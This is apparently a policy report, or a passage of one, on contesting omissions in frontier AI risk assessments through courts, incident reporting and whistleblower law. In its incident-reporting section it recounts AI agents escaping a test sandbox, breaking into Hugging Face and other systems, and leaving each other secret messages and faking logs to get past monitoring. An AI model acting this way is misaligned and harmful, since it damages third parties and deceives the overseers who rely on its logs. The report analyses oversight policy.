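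In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a campaign group challenged a planned waste store at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the group. It held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not refuse to consider a terrorist attack on the grounds that it was "remote and highly speculative".

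The Third Circuit disagreed three years later. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its licence. Writing for the court, Roth (2009), in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gave two independent reasons for rejecting the claim:

- The connection between the licence and the harm was too weak. An attack would require a crime by someone else and a failure by the agencies responsible for preventing it, and the NRC doesn't control the airspace above a reactor.
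- The NRC had already studied sabotage at nuclear plants in general and concluded that the damage would be no worse than that from a severe accident. New Jersey offered no evidence that an attack on Oyster Creek would be different.

Roth acknowledged that the cases differed because Diablo Canyon involved a new facility, while Oyster Creek already existed. But she mainly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit about the legal test.

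Many of the worst AI hazards involve a criminal using a model, so a developer might argue that the criminal, rather than the model's release, causes the harm. This argument is less convincing than it was for Oyster Creek, because a model might give an attacker instructions, whereas renewing a reactor's licence doesn't help anyone fly a plane into it. SB 53 also expressly covers help with weapons of mass destruction.

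Winning the legal argument didn't stop the Diablo Canyon store. The NRC studied the effects of an attack, concluded that they would not be significant, and kept its approval in place. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2011.

### How far downstream must an assessment look?

Courts have also disagreed about harms that happen after a product leaves the site. In 2019 Surrey County Council, in southern England, allowed a company to extract oil at Horse Hill for 20 years. The company's environmental assessment covered about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from the site. It left out the emissions from burning the oil, which would exceed 10 million tonnes, more than 70 times the site's emissions.

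Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the permission, and the UK Supreme Court cancelled it by three votes to two in *Finch* (2024). The parties agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil, so the majority held that the resulting emissions were an effect of extracting it. The council could still approve such a project, but only after considering its full emissions.

The US Supreme Court took a very different approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The board's environmental review ran to more than 3,600 pages but didn't fully analyse the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the effects of refining the oil elsewhere. An appeal court overturned the approval for that reason.

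All eight justices who took part voted to reverse the appeal court. The majority told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on how far a review should extend. It also held that NEPA didn't require the board to study the effects of separate projects it didn't regulate, such as oil wells and refineries. The majority added that even a flawed review wouldn't necessarily justify cancelling an approval.

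The reasoning in *Finch* may not extend to AI developers, although the case looks more useful to someone challenging one. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the majority judgment, contrasted oil with steel. A steelmaker can't predict which cars or aircraft its steel will go into, so its assessment need not cover their emissions. A general-purpose AI model is more like steel than oil, since customers use it for thousands of different purposes. The EU Code of Practice avoids some of this argument by naming four risks that signatories must always assess.

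### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The British facial recognition case, *Bridges* (2020), is closer to AI. South Wales Police used software to scan faces in public and compare them with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged two uses of the system, one on a shopping street in December 2017 and one at a protest the following March.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the police for three reasons. Their rules gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the system and whom to put on the list. Their data protection impact assessment didn't properly deal with the risks to people's rights, because the police wrongly believed that their rules adequately protected privacy. And they had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

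Bridges didn't have to prove that the software was biased. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their actions might affect equality, and the police had not checked the software for bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable but said it didn't excuse the police from their duty.

The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but didn't permanently ban the technology, and the force later resumed using it. When campaign groups can't sue a developer, the ruling still lets them challenge a British public body that uses a frontier model without considering whether the model discriminates. Such a challenge can cover only hazards that the public body has a duty to consider, so it wouldn't make the developer assess whether its agents might escape.

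### What can outsiders do about frontier AI?

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the act gives outsiders no right to enforce a developer's duty to assess risks. Employees can sue over retaliation, but the Midas Project, a campaign group, could only accuse OpenAI publicly and hope that the state would act.

California's unfair competition law might provide a way around this. Someone who lost money or property because a business broke another law can sue under it, sometimes even if that other law doesn't allow private suits. Hugging Face, for example, might argue that OpenAI's failure to follow its own framework led to the July attack, which cost Hugging Face money. It would have to prove both the breach and that the breach caused its loss. The court could order OpenAI to change its conduct or return money, but not to pay ordinary damages. Nobody appears to have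 tested such a claim based on SB 53.

People injured by a model can also sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law. Adam Raine's parents did so in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's death. Such cases can force a company to hand over internal documents, including ones about hazards it left out of its risk assessment, but only after someone has been hurt.

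The EU gives outsiders more formal ways to alert the regulator, though they can't make it act.

| Route | Who may use it | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 civil penalty | California's attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| California's unfair competition law | Private people or companies that lost money or property | A court order or return of money, if a court accepts SB 53 as the basis |
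| SB 53 incident report | Any member of the public | A report to the Office of Emergency Services, with no guaranteed investigation |
| Complaint under Article 89 of the EU AI Act | Downstream providers | A Commission investigation, if it chooses to open one |
| Alert under Article 90 of the EU AI Act | The EU's scientific panel | An information request or a test of the model, if the Commission agrees |

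A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model. Its complaint must set out the facts, the provisions it thinks the developer broke, and why it thinks so. Downstream providers may notice hazards the developer missed, because they see how the model behaves in a particular product, but they may be reluctant to accuse a supplier they depend on. A campaign group that put its own chatbot into service using a frontier model might qualify as a downstream provider, though nobody seems to have tried this.

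The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, even if no one has been harmed. A campaign group can't issue an alert, but it can send its evidence to the panel. Article 85 of the act also lets anyone complain to a national authority. However, national authorities mostly supervise AI systems, while the duty to assess systemic risk applies to models, which the Commission supervises.

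A campaign group would struggle to challenge the Commission in court for ignoring a complaint. EU courts generally hear a challenge to a decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns the claimant directly and individually. A risk shared by everyone in Europe doesn't meet that test.

American courts would raise a similar objection. People who live within 50 miles of a reactor can use that distance to argue for standing, but a model that might help someone release a virus doesn't endanger one particular area. A judge might decide that a risk to everybody gives no individual standing, or that the injury is too speculative. Hugging Face would have a much stronger case because it has already suffered an attack.

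The larger problem is that no regulator has to accept a developer's risk assessment, so there is no decision to challenge. A British-style permissioning regime would create one, and the MONITOR Act's requirement for prior approval might too. Outsiders could then ask a court whether the regulator had a lawful basis for approving an assessment that omitted a hazard. After *Seven County*, American judges might defer to the regulator on the assessment's scope unless Congress listed the hazards the regulator had to consider. Congress could also give affected people a right to a hearing, as the Atomic Energy Act does.

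### Is the information worth the delay?

Court cases can take longer than an AI model stays current. *Finch* ended almost five years after the council granted permission, and *Bridges* more than two and a half years after the first disputed use. *Tipakalippa* was unusually quick, taking nine months from acceptance to the final ruling.

Even the faster timetable the NRC proposed in March would be slow for AI. A board would typically decide whether to admit a contention 112 days after the notice of a hearing, whereas OpenAI reportedly waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly.

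A ruling on one project can also affect many others. NOPSEMA's *Outcome of Santos Barossa court hearing* (2022) warned that the *Tipakalippa* ruling affected every environment plan that was under assessment or not yet submitted. According to CommBar Matters, 43 plans were under assessment after the ruling, and NOPSEMA had approved only one of them by February 2023. Some of that delay arose because companies had to consult people they should have consulted earlier, but companies also had to wait while the regulator worked out what the ruling required.

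People who want to stop a project such as an oil field for other reasons can search its assessment for gaps to challenge in court, and they will always find something the developer could have studied in more detail. Developers may respond by writing longer assessments to protect themselves, although the Utah railway's 3,600-page assessment didn't prevent a lawsuit. The extra length also makes real omissions harder to find.

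The challenges did produce new information that regulators and the public could examine. Santos consulted the Tiwi Islanders, Long Mott scheduled its fuel tests, and the NRC studied an attack on Diablo Canyon. None of these examples shows that the extra work made a project safer, and Long Mott might have supplied its schedule anyway, because NRC staff were also reviewing the application.

A right to contest omissions in AI risk assessments could keep much of this benefit without the longest delays. The NRC's contention of omission is a good template because the challenger has to identify a specific missing analysis that the law requires, and the developer can end the dispute by supplying it. A tribunal could set a deadline for the analysis and leave the AI model available in the meantime, unless there was evidence of serious danger. That would make litigation less attractive to people who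 mainly want delay. The right would also need a rule against token answers, since a developer could otherwise write one paragraph on the missing hazard and claim the dispute was resolved.

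## Does incident reporting reveal harms that risk assessments left out?

In medicine and aviation, incident reports have revealed harms that risk assessments missed, but they have revealed much less about frontier AI so far. OpenAI notified the EU after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but California officials decided that their state's law didn't require a report.

A reviewer or a court has to notice that a hazard is missing from a risk assessment. An incident the developer didn't predict can expose the omission even if nobody has read the assessment.

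### How a report corrects a risk assessment

AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine shows how this works when it goes well.

1. Event. In early 2021 a few people who had received the vaccine developed unusual blood clots together with low levels of platelets.
2. Report. Doctors told their national authorities, and the cases reached a shared European database.
3. Analysis. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people.
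4. Revised hazard list. In April 2021 the agency added the clots to the vaccine's known side effects, and several countries stopped giving it to younger people.

The trials behind the vaccine's approval could hardly have found this. The reported rate was about one case in 290,000 people, and about 12,000 people had received the vaccine in those trials. The expected number of cases among them was

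12,000 ÷ 290,000 ≈ 0.04.

An AI developer's tests have the same limitation, since a behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks may appear only after release. Even then, the developer may not notice it, or may decide it isn't serious enough to report. If the developer does report it, the account may be too short to explain the cause, or may go to an office with no duty to act on it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

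OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters to measure accurately how well the models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports OpenAI's account that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

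Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days later. The first to notice a new AI hazard may therefore be the victim, who has no way of knowing what the developer's risk assessment covered.

There had been earlier signs in May. OpenAI detected irregular activity that month, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Reuters later linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Independent security researchers said the agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that month and had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm they had looked for flaws.

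A report in May might not have prevented the July attack on another company, but it would have given a regulator about two months beforehand to ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of its agents escaping.

The investigation afterwards was also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published their findings in late August. OpenAI had limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they had agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Someone trying to correct OpenAI's risk assessment would need that information.

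OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic and Meta to disclose similar breakouts within days. It isn't clear whether the two companies already knew about these or found them by checking their records after reading OpenAI's account.

### Why California's law didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the state's SB 53, a developer must report only the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the law defines.

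1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A thief could copy the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering this category, as long as no one got hurt.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The attack did far less damage than SB 53's definition of that term requires.
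3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again they injured nobody.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No harm needs to have occurred. However, the behaviour doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

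The fourth category makes Snow's conclusion less obvious. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

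The state could still argue that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 provides no method for measuring such an increase. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The emergency services office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the statement doesn't explain why this incident failed the fourth test.

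The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm". This spares developers from reporting every failed test, but the state loses early warnings.

### What California does with a report

Even when an incident meets the reporting threshold, the report may reveal little about a hazard the risk assessment left out. It must state the date, why the event qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally, and include a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or say whether its risk assessment covered the hazard.

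The Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report. The act's reporting section, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces, gives the office no power to order a new risk assessment. The office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's records law.

From January 2027, the office must also publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the incidents. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. If the office removes every detail that could identify a company, other developers may not learn enough from the summary to check for the same hazard.

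Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs better information about incidents. They expect incidents involving frontier models to become more frequent and more serious.

### What must companies report elsewhere?

The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January, are similar to California's. New York's differs mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents, and it probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. The EU requires reports on a wider range of incidents.

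| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of four critical safety incidents, most of which require serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", including serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code of Practice |

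The EU's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks involving a model.

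OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office but filed no formal report about RubyGems or the German website, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but independent researchers had to uncover the incident first. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly and notes that the AI Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be.

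Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that lawyers disagree, according to Constantin, about whether the act covers incidents that begin in internal tests. Another is that an event must lead to harm to count as a serious incident. If an agent escapes but does nothing harmful, its escape probably doesn't count, even though it may be the clearest warning a developer ever gets.

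This fits badly with what the European Commission wants from incident reports. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models, describes them as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns.

The Code requires more follow-up to an incident report than California's law does. Signatories must analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns they have seen, which can include near misses. An incident can also oblige them to update their assessment of the model, a step with no equivalent in California's law.

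The Australian government learned even later that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the magazine Information Age, the break-in happened in June 2026 and the government found out in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify a foreign government whose systems its model has entered, and foreign governments aren't on the list of bodies with which California may share a report. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it can't do so until it notices the breach.

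### Did California lower its threshold?

On 21 August, OpenAI published a request to change SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. These would include conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

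The word "could" would extend the definition to near misses. But the definition closely describes the accident that OpenAI had just had. It would not cover an agent that deceived its developer without approaching another company's systems, or a model that gave someone dangerous help with biology.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting on its own in ways its user hadn't requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Incidents of either kind would have been reportable even if no one had yet been harmed.

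The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request, and there is no sign that any of these changes became law. Legislators did pass two bills on AI auditors and independent verification organisations, described in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In September, Governor Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had worked together to defeat their developers' security. In November, his office announced further steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But a governor can't change a statute by executive order, so the four categories will stay as they are unless the legislature amends them.

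### Drug side effects

Frontier AI has little record of incident reporting to judge. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Medicines regulators, by contrast, have collected reports of side effects since the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

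Reporting systems for drug side effects miss most cases. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared the number of side effects reported with the number researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The median was only somewhat lower, at 85%, in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

Later work suggests that reporting rates vary widely around the average. In 2017 Yasser Alatawi and Richard Hansen estimated that the US Food and Drug Administration received reports of well under 1% of cases of some side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, but 44% of cases of others. A side effect's severity and publicity can both affect how often people report it.

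In 2009, Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals don't report adverse drug reactions. In 95% of the studies, some professionals believed they only needed to report severe reactions. In 72%, some feared looking foolish if they reported a mere suspicion. An AI engineer who sees an agent do something odd that causes no damage could easily think the same way.

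Drug regulators can still find new hazards because they compare proportions as well as totals. Suppose a regulator has 500 reports about a drug and 20 of them, or 4%, mention liver failure. If liver failure makes up 0.5% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is

4% ÷ 0.5% = 8,

which would lead the regulator to investigate. If doctors had reported every case instead of 6% of them, all the numbers would be larger but the ratio would be the same. The method fails if doctors report one drug's effects more readily than another's, for instance after a newspaper story.

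This works less well for AI because serious incidents are rarer. If a drug harms 1,000 people and doctors report 6% of cases, the regulator receives about 60 reports. If agents escape from developers ten times and each escape has a 6% chance of leading to a report, the chance that the regulator hears about even one is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46,

or 46%. An AI regulator therefore needs a much higher reporting rate than a drug regulator does.

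American drug law also has a reporting rule that AI laws lack. A company normally has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and "unexpected", meaning that the drug's label doesn't list it. The rule gives priority to hazards the company left out. Vague wording on the label doesn't exempt the company, because a reaction also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label indicates.

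### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

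The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, remove identifying details, look for hazards, and send alerts to people who can fix them. Before the pandemic they received roughly 100,000 reports a year.

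Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days

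A pilot who has made an embarrassing mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it. The programme is suited to finding hazards that nobody had listed, because a pilot can describe any safety problem without fitting it into a legal category. It can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report and NASA doesn't verify most of what they write.

But reports fix hazards only if the people with the power to act use it. In November 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a captain who flew the aircraft complained through NASA's reporting programme that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA could pass on the complaint but couldn't ground the aircraft or make Boeing rewrite the manual.

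### DuPont and PFOA

Since 1976, American chemical law has required a company to immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of hazards, so as written it is much better than SB 53 for finding hazards that risk assessments left out.

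DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It later found PFOA in public drinking water near the plant. The EPA alleged that DuPont had failed to report either discovery.

The agency learned about the problem through a lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying near the plant, obtained DuPont's internal documents and sent copies to regulators in 2001, twenty years after the test on the worker. The EPA brought its case in 2004. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting it had broken the law. It was the largest civil administrative penalty the EPA had obtained, but the total was about 0.06% of DuPont's sales that year.

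An independent panel of scientists later found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. An earlier report would not have established all of these links, but it could have prompted the research sooner and warned people about their water.

DuPont wasn't the only company to hold back information. In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced and capped penalties if they searched their files and handed over studies they should have reported, and companies sent in more than 10,000. The offer meant light penalties for years of failing to report, but regulators got far more information than they would have by waiting for lawsuits.

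### What would make AI reports reveal unlisted hazards?

A good reporting rule for AI would start with a low threshold. Developers would report an agent that escaped, gained access it shouldn't have had or hid its actions, whether or not it hurt anyone. The obvious objection is that trivial reports would bury the important ones. Suppose each of five developers had 80 such events a year, a figure based on California's complaint against OpenAI, and an official spent two days on each. The work would take

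5 × 80 × 2 = 800 days,

or fewer than four full-time staff. A regulator could manage that, though the number would grow as companies ran more agents.

The rule would also need an open category, because any fixed list of incidents would leave some out, just as a fixed list of hazards does. Borrowing from American drug law, the rule could require developers to report any serious or unauthorised behaviour that their latest risk assessment didn't cover. Each developer would then have to compare the event with its own assessment. Without a rule like the one for drug labels, a developer could list "loss of control" in general terms and then treat every escape as expected.

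Protection for companies that report is harder to design. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still investigate, however. OpenAI has faced subpoenas, questions from the Commission and a lawsuit since it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Some of that was deserved because the attack harmed another company, but it could still discourage other developers from disclosing an escape that no outsider has noticed.

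Aviation's compromise would suit near misses. A developer that promptly reported an accidental escape could avoid a fine, but it would get no protection for an attack on another company, a deliberate violation or a late report. The penalty for concealment would have to be much higher than SB 53's maximum fine. Otherwise, as DuPont's settlement suggests, a company might reasonably prefer to conceal an incident and risk the fine.

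Finally, someone would have to act on the reports. A regulator could be given 30 days either to ask the developer for a revised assessment or to record why none was needed. It could also send an anonymized description of the hazard to every other developer and require each to say whether its own assessment covered it. Such a warning could have helped TWA's pilots in 1974 and other AI developers in May 2026.

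## Does the law protect employees who reveal an omitted risk?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all protect some employees who reveal that a risk assessment left out a hazard. Their laws generally protect only employees who tell a manager or a public authority, and none clearly covers an employee who tells an outside evaluator instead.

Insiders matter most when a company knows about a hazard and omits it from its risk assessment. A regulator can demand documents but can't easily tell whether the reply is complete. The California Attorney General alleges, in its case over the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI broke its internal policies. An employee who had worked on the company's tests could tell the state which records would show this.

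In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave American authorities and the Wall Street Journal thousands of pages of internal documents. They included research by Facebook staff suggesting that Instagram worsened some teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. Facebook said the newspaper had misrepresented the research, but outsiders couldn't argue about what it meant until Haugen released it.

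Sometimes an employee thinks of a hazard but can't persuade anyone to put it in the assessment. An insider is less useful if nobody at the company thought of the hazard.

### Whom and what SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules, which are in California's Labor Code, bar a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for making a protected report, or from using a policy or contract to prevent one.

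A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition includes staff who test models for dangerous abilities, and probably engineers who guard a model's weights against theft. It excludes most of the people who build and sell the company's products.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

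- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements.

An employee who is wrong can still be protected if the belief was reasonable. If the developer promised in its framework to assess whether agents could escape and never did, the employee can report a violation, however little damage an escape might do. If the developer made no such promise, the employee needs reason to think the hazard meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

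The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators or the EU's AI Office. Luskin (2025) asks in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The second question hardly matters, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority.

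### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accused of wrongdoing.

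Anonymous reporting could alert a board to an omitted hazard that managers had kept quiet. But anonymity may offer little protection. If only five people saw a worrying test result, the company can probably guess who reported it.

Employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The state keeps their reports out of public records, and from January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of them each year. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to investigate a report or make the developer assess the hazard.

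### What happens if the company retaliates?

An employee who sues must show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than the employee's, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose an evaluator reports a missing hazard on Monday, and on Friday the company fires her for copying a confidential file. If she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company has to show that it would have fired her for copying the file even if she had reported nothing. It could support that claim with records of earlier dismissals for the same offence, but records of colleagues who had copied files and kept their jobs would weaken it.

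The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in effect during an appeal.

An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can recover lawyers' fees. Luskin criticises the act for not mentioning back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which are typical in whistleblower law. But the act lets employees combine its remedies with those under other California laws, including the state's general whistleblower law, which lets them claim damages.

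### Three people notice the same omission

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to assess whether agents could escape during internal tests. A safety evaluator, an engineer who works on a coding product, and a self-employed contractor who helps grade test results each discover that the company skipped this assessment. All three tell California's attorney general, and the company ends their work.

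| Person | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by California's general law? | What if the framework had promised nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic |
| Product engineer | Probably not | Yes, for reporting a violation of SB 53 | Probably not, unless the omission broke another law |
| Contractor | No | Not unless the law treats the contractor as an employee | Probably not |

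California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their report discloses a violation of state or federal law. SB 53 specifically preserves the right of employees outside safety roles to use it. Section 1102.5 also covers reports to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53's list of recipients omits.

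In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even if the person receiving it already knows about the violation. This matters for withheld hazards because an employee's manager may be the person who left the hazard out.

Contractors have the weakest position. California presumes that many workers are employees unless the company shows they are independent, so some people whom a developer calls contractors could still qualify as employees. But a court would have to find that they were employees before it considered whether the company had retaliated.

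The general law's main gap is in protecting employees who reveal a dangerous omission that breaks no rule. These employees can try to gain protection by linking their safety concerns to future lawbreaking, as Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, has done. Kim sued in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. He argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

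SB 53 wasn't in force when Kim lost his job. His wrongful discharge claim relies on a judge-made rule that lets employees sue if a company fires them for a reason that violates public policy. Luskin thinks this rule gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's hurdles. But California courts require the policy to be based on a constitution, statute or regulation, so the rule may not help with a hazard that no law addresses.

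### Did late amendments weaken SB 53?

SB 53 originally protected many more people. An early analysis by the California Assembly described protections for employees and contractors. In early September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators limited the protections to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents.

The nonprofit news outlet San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts of the bill had also covered board members and corporate officers. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, objected that the bill now protected only some workers who report certain kinds of threat.

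Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, some would use them unfairly, and that developers had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a spokesman for Senator Wiener said the changes came out of discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, but called the law a bold step because it protects people who report dangerous practices that may not be illegal.

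Gandhi's argument about trade secrets isn't very convincing. SB 53 protects reports to managers and government authorities, not to newspapers or competitors, and the state keeps the reports confidential. Letting a product engineer or a contractor make the same report would add little risk of publicity. On Wiener's claim, the Public Press found that federal aviation, car and railway laws already protected people who report safety hazards, including contractors.

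Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The Public Press reported that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but the statute doesn't support that reading. Its list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, helps define which jobs make an employee covered.

### Protection in the EU, New York and Illinois

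The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as current employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report to the authorities without telling the company first. If they then suffer harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for reasons other than the report.

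The directive protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to take appropriate action in time or when the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

The report must still concern a breach of the law, but an employee who knows that a developer ignored loss of control can cite the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks.

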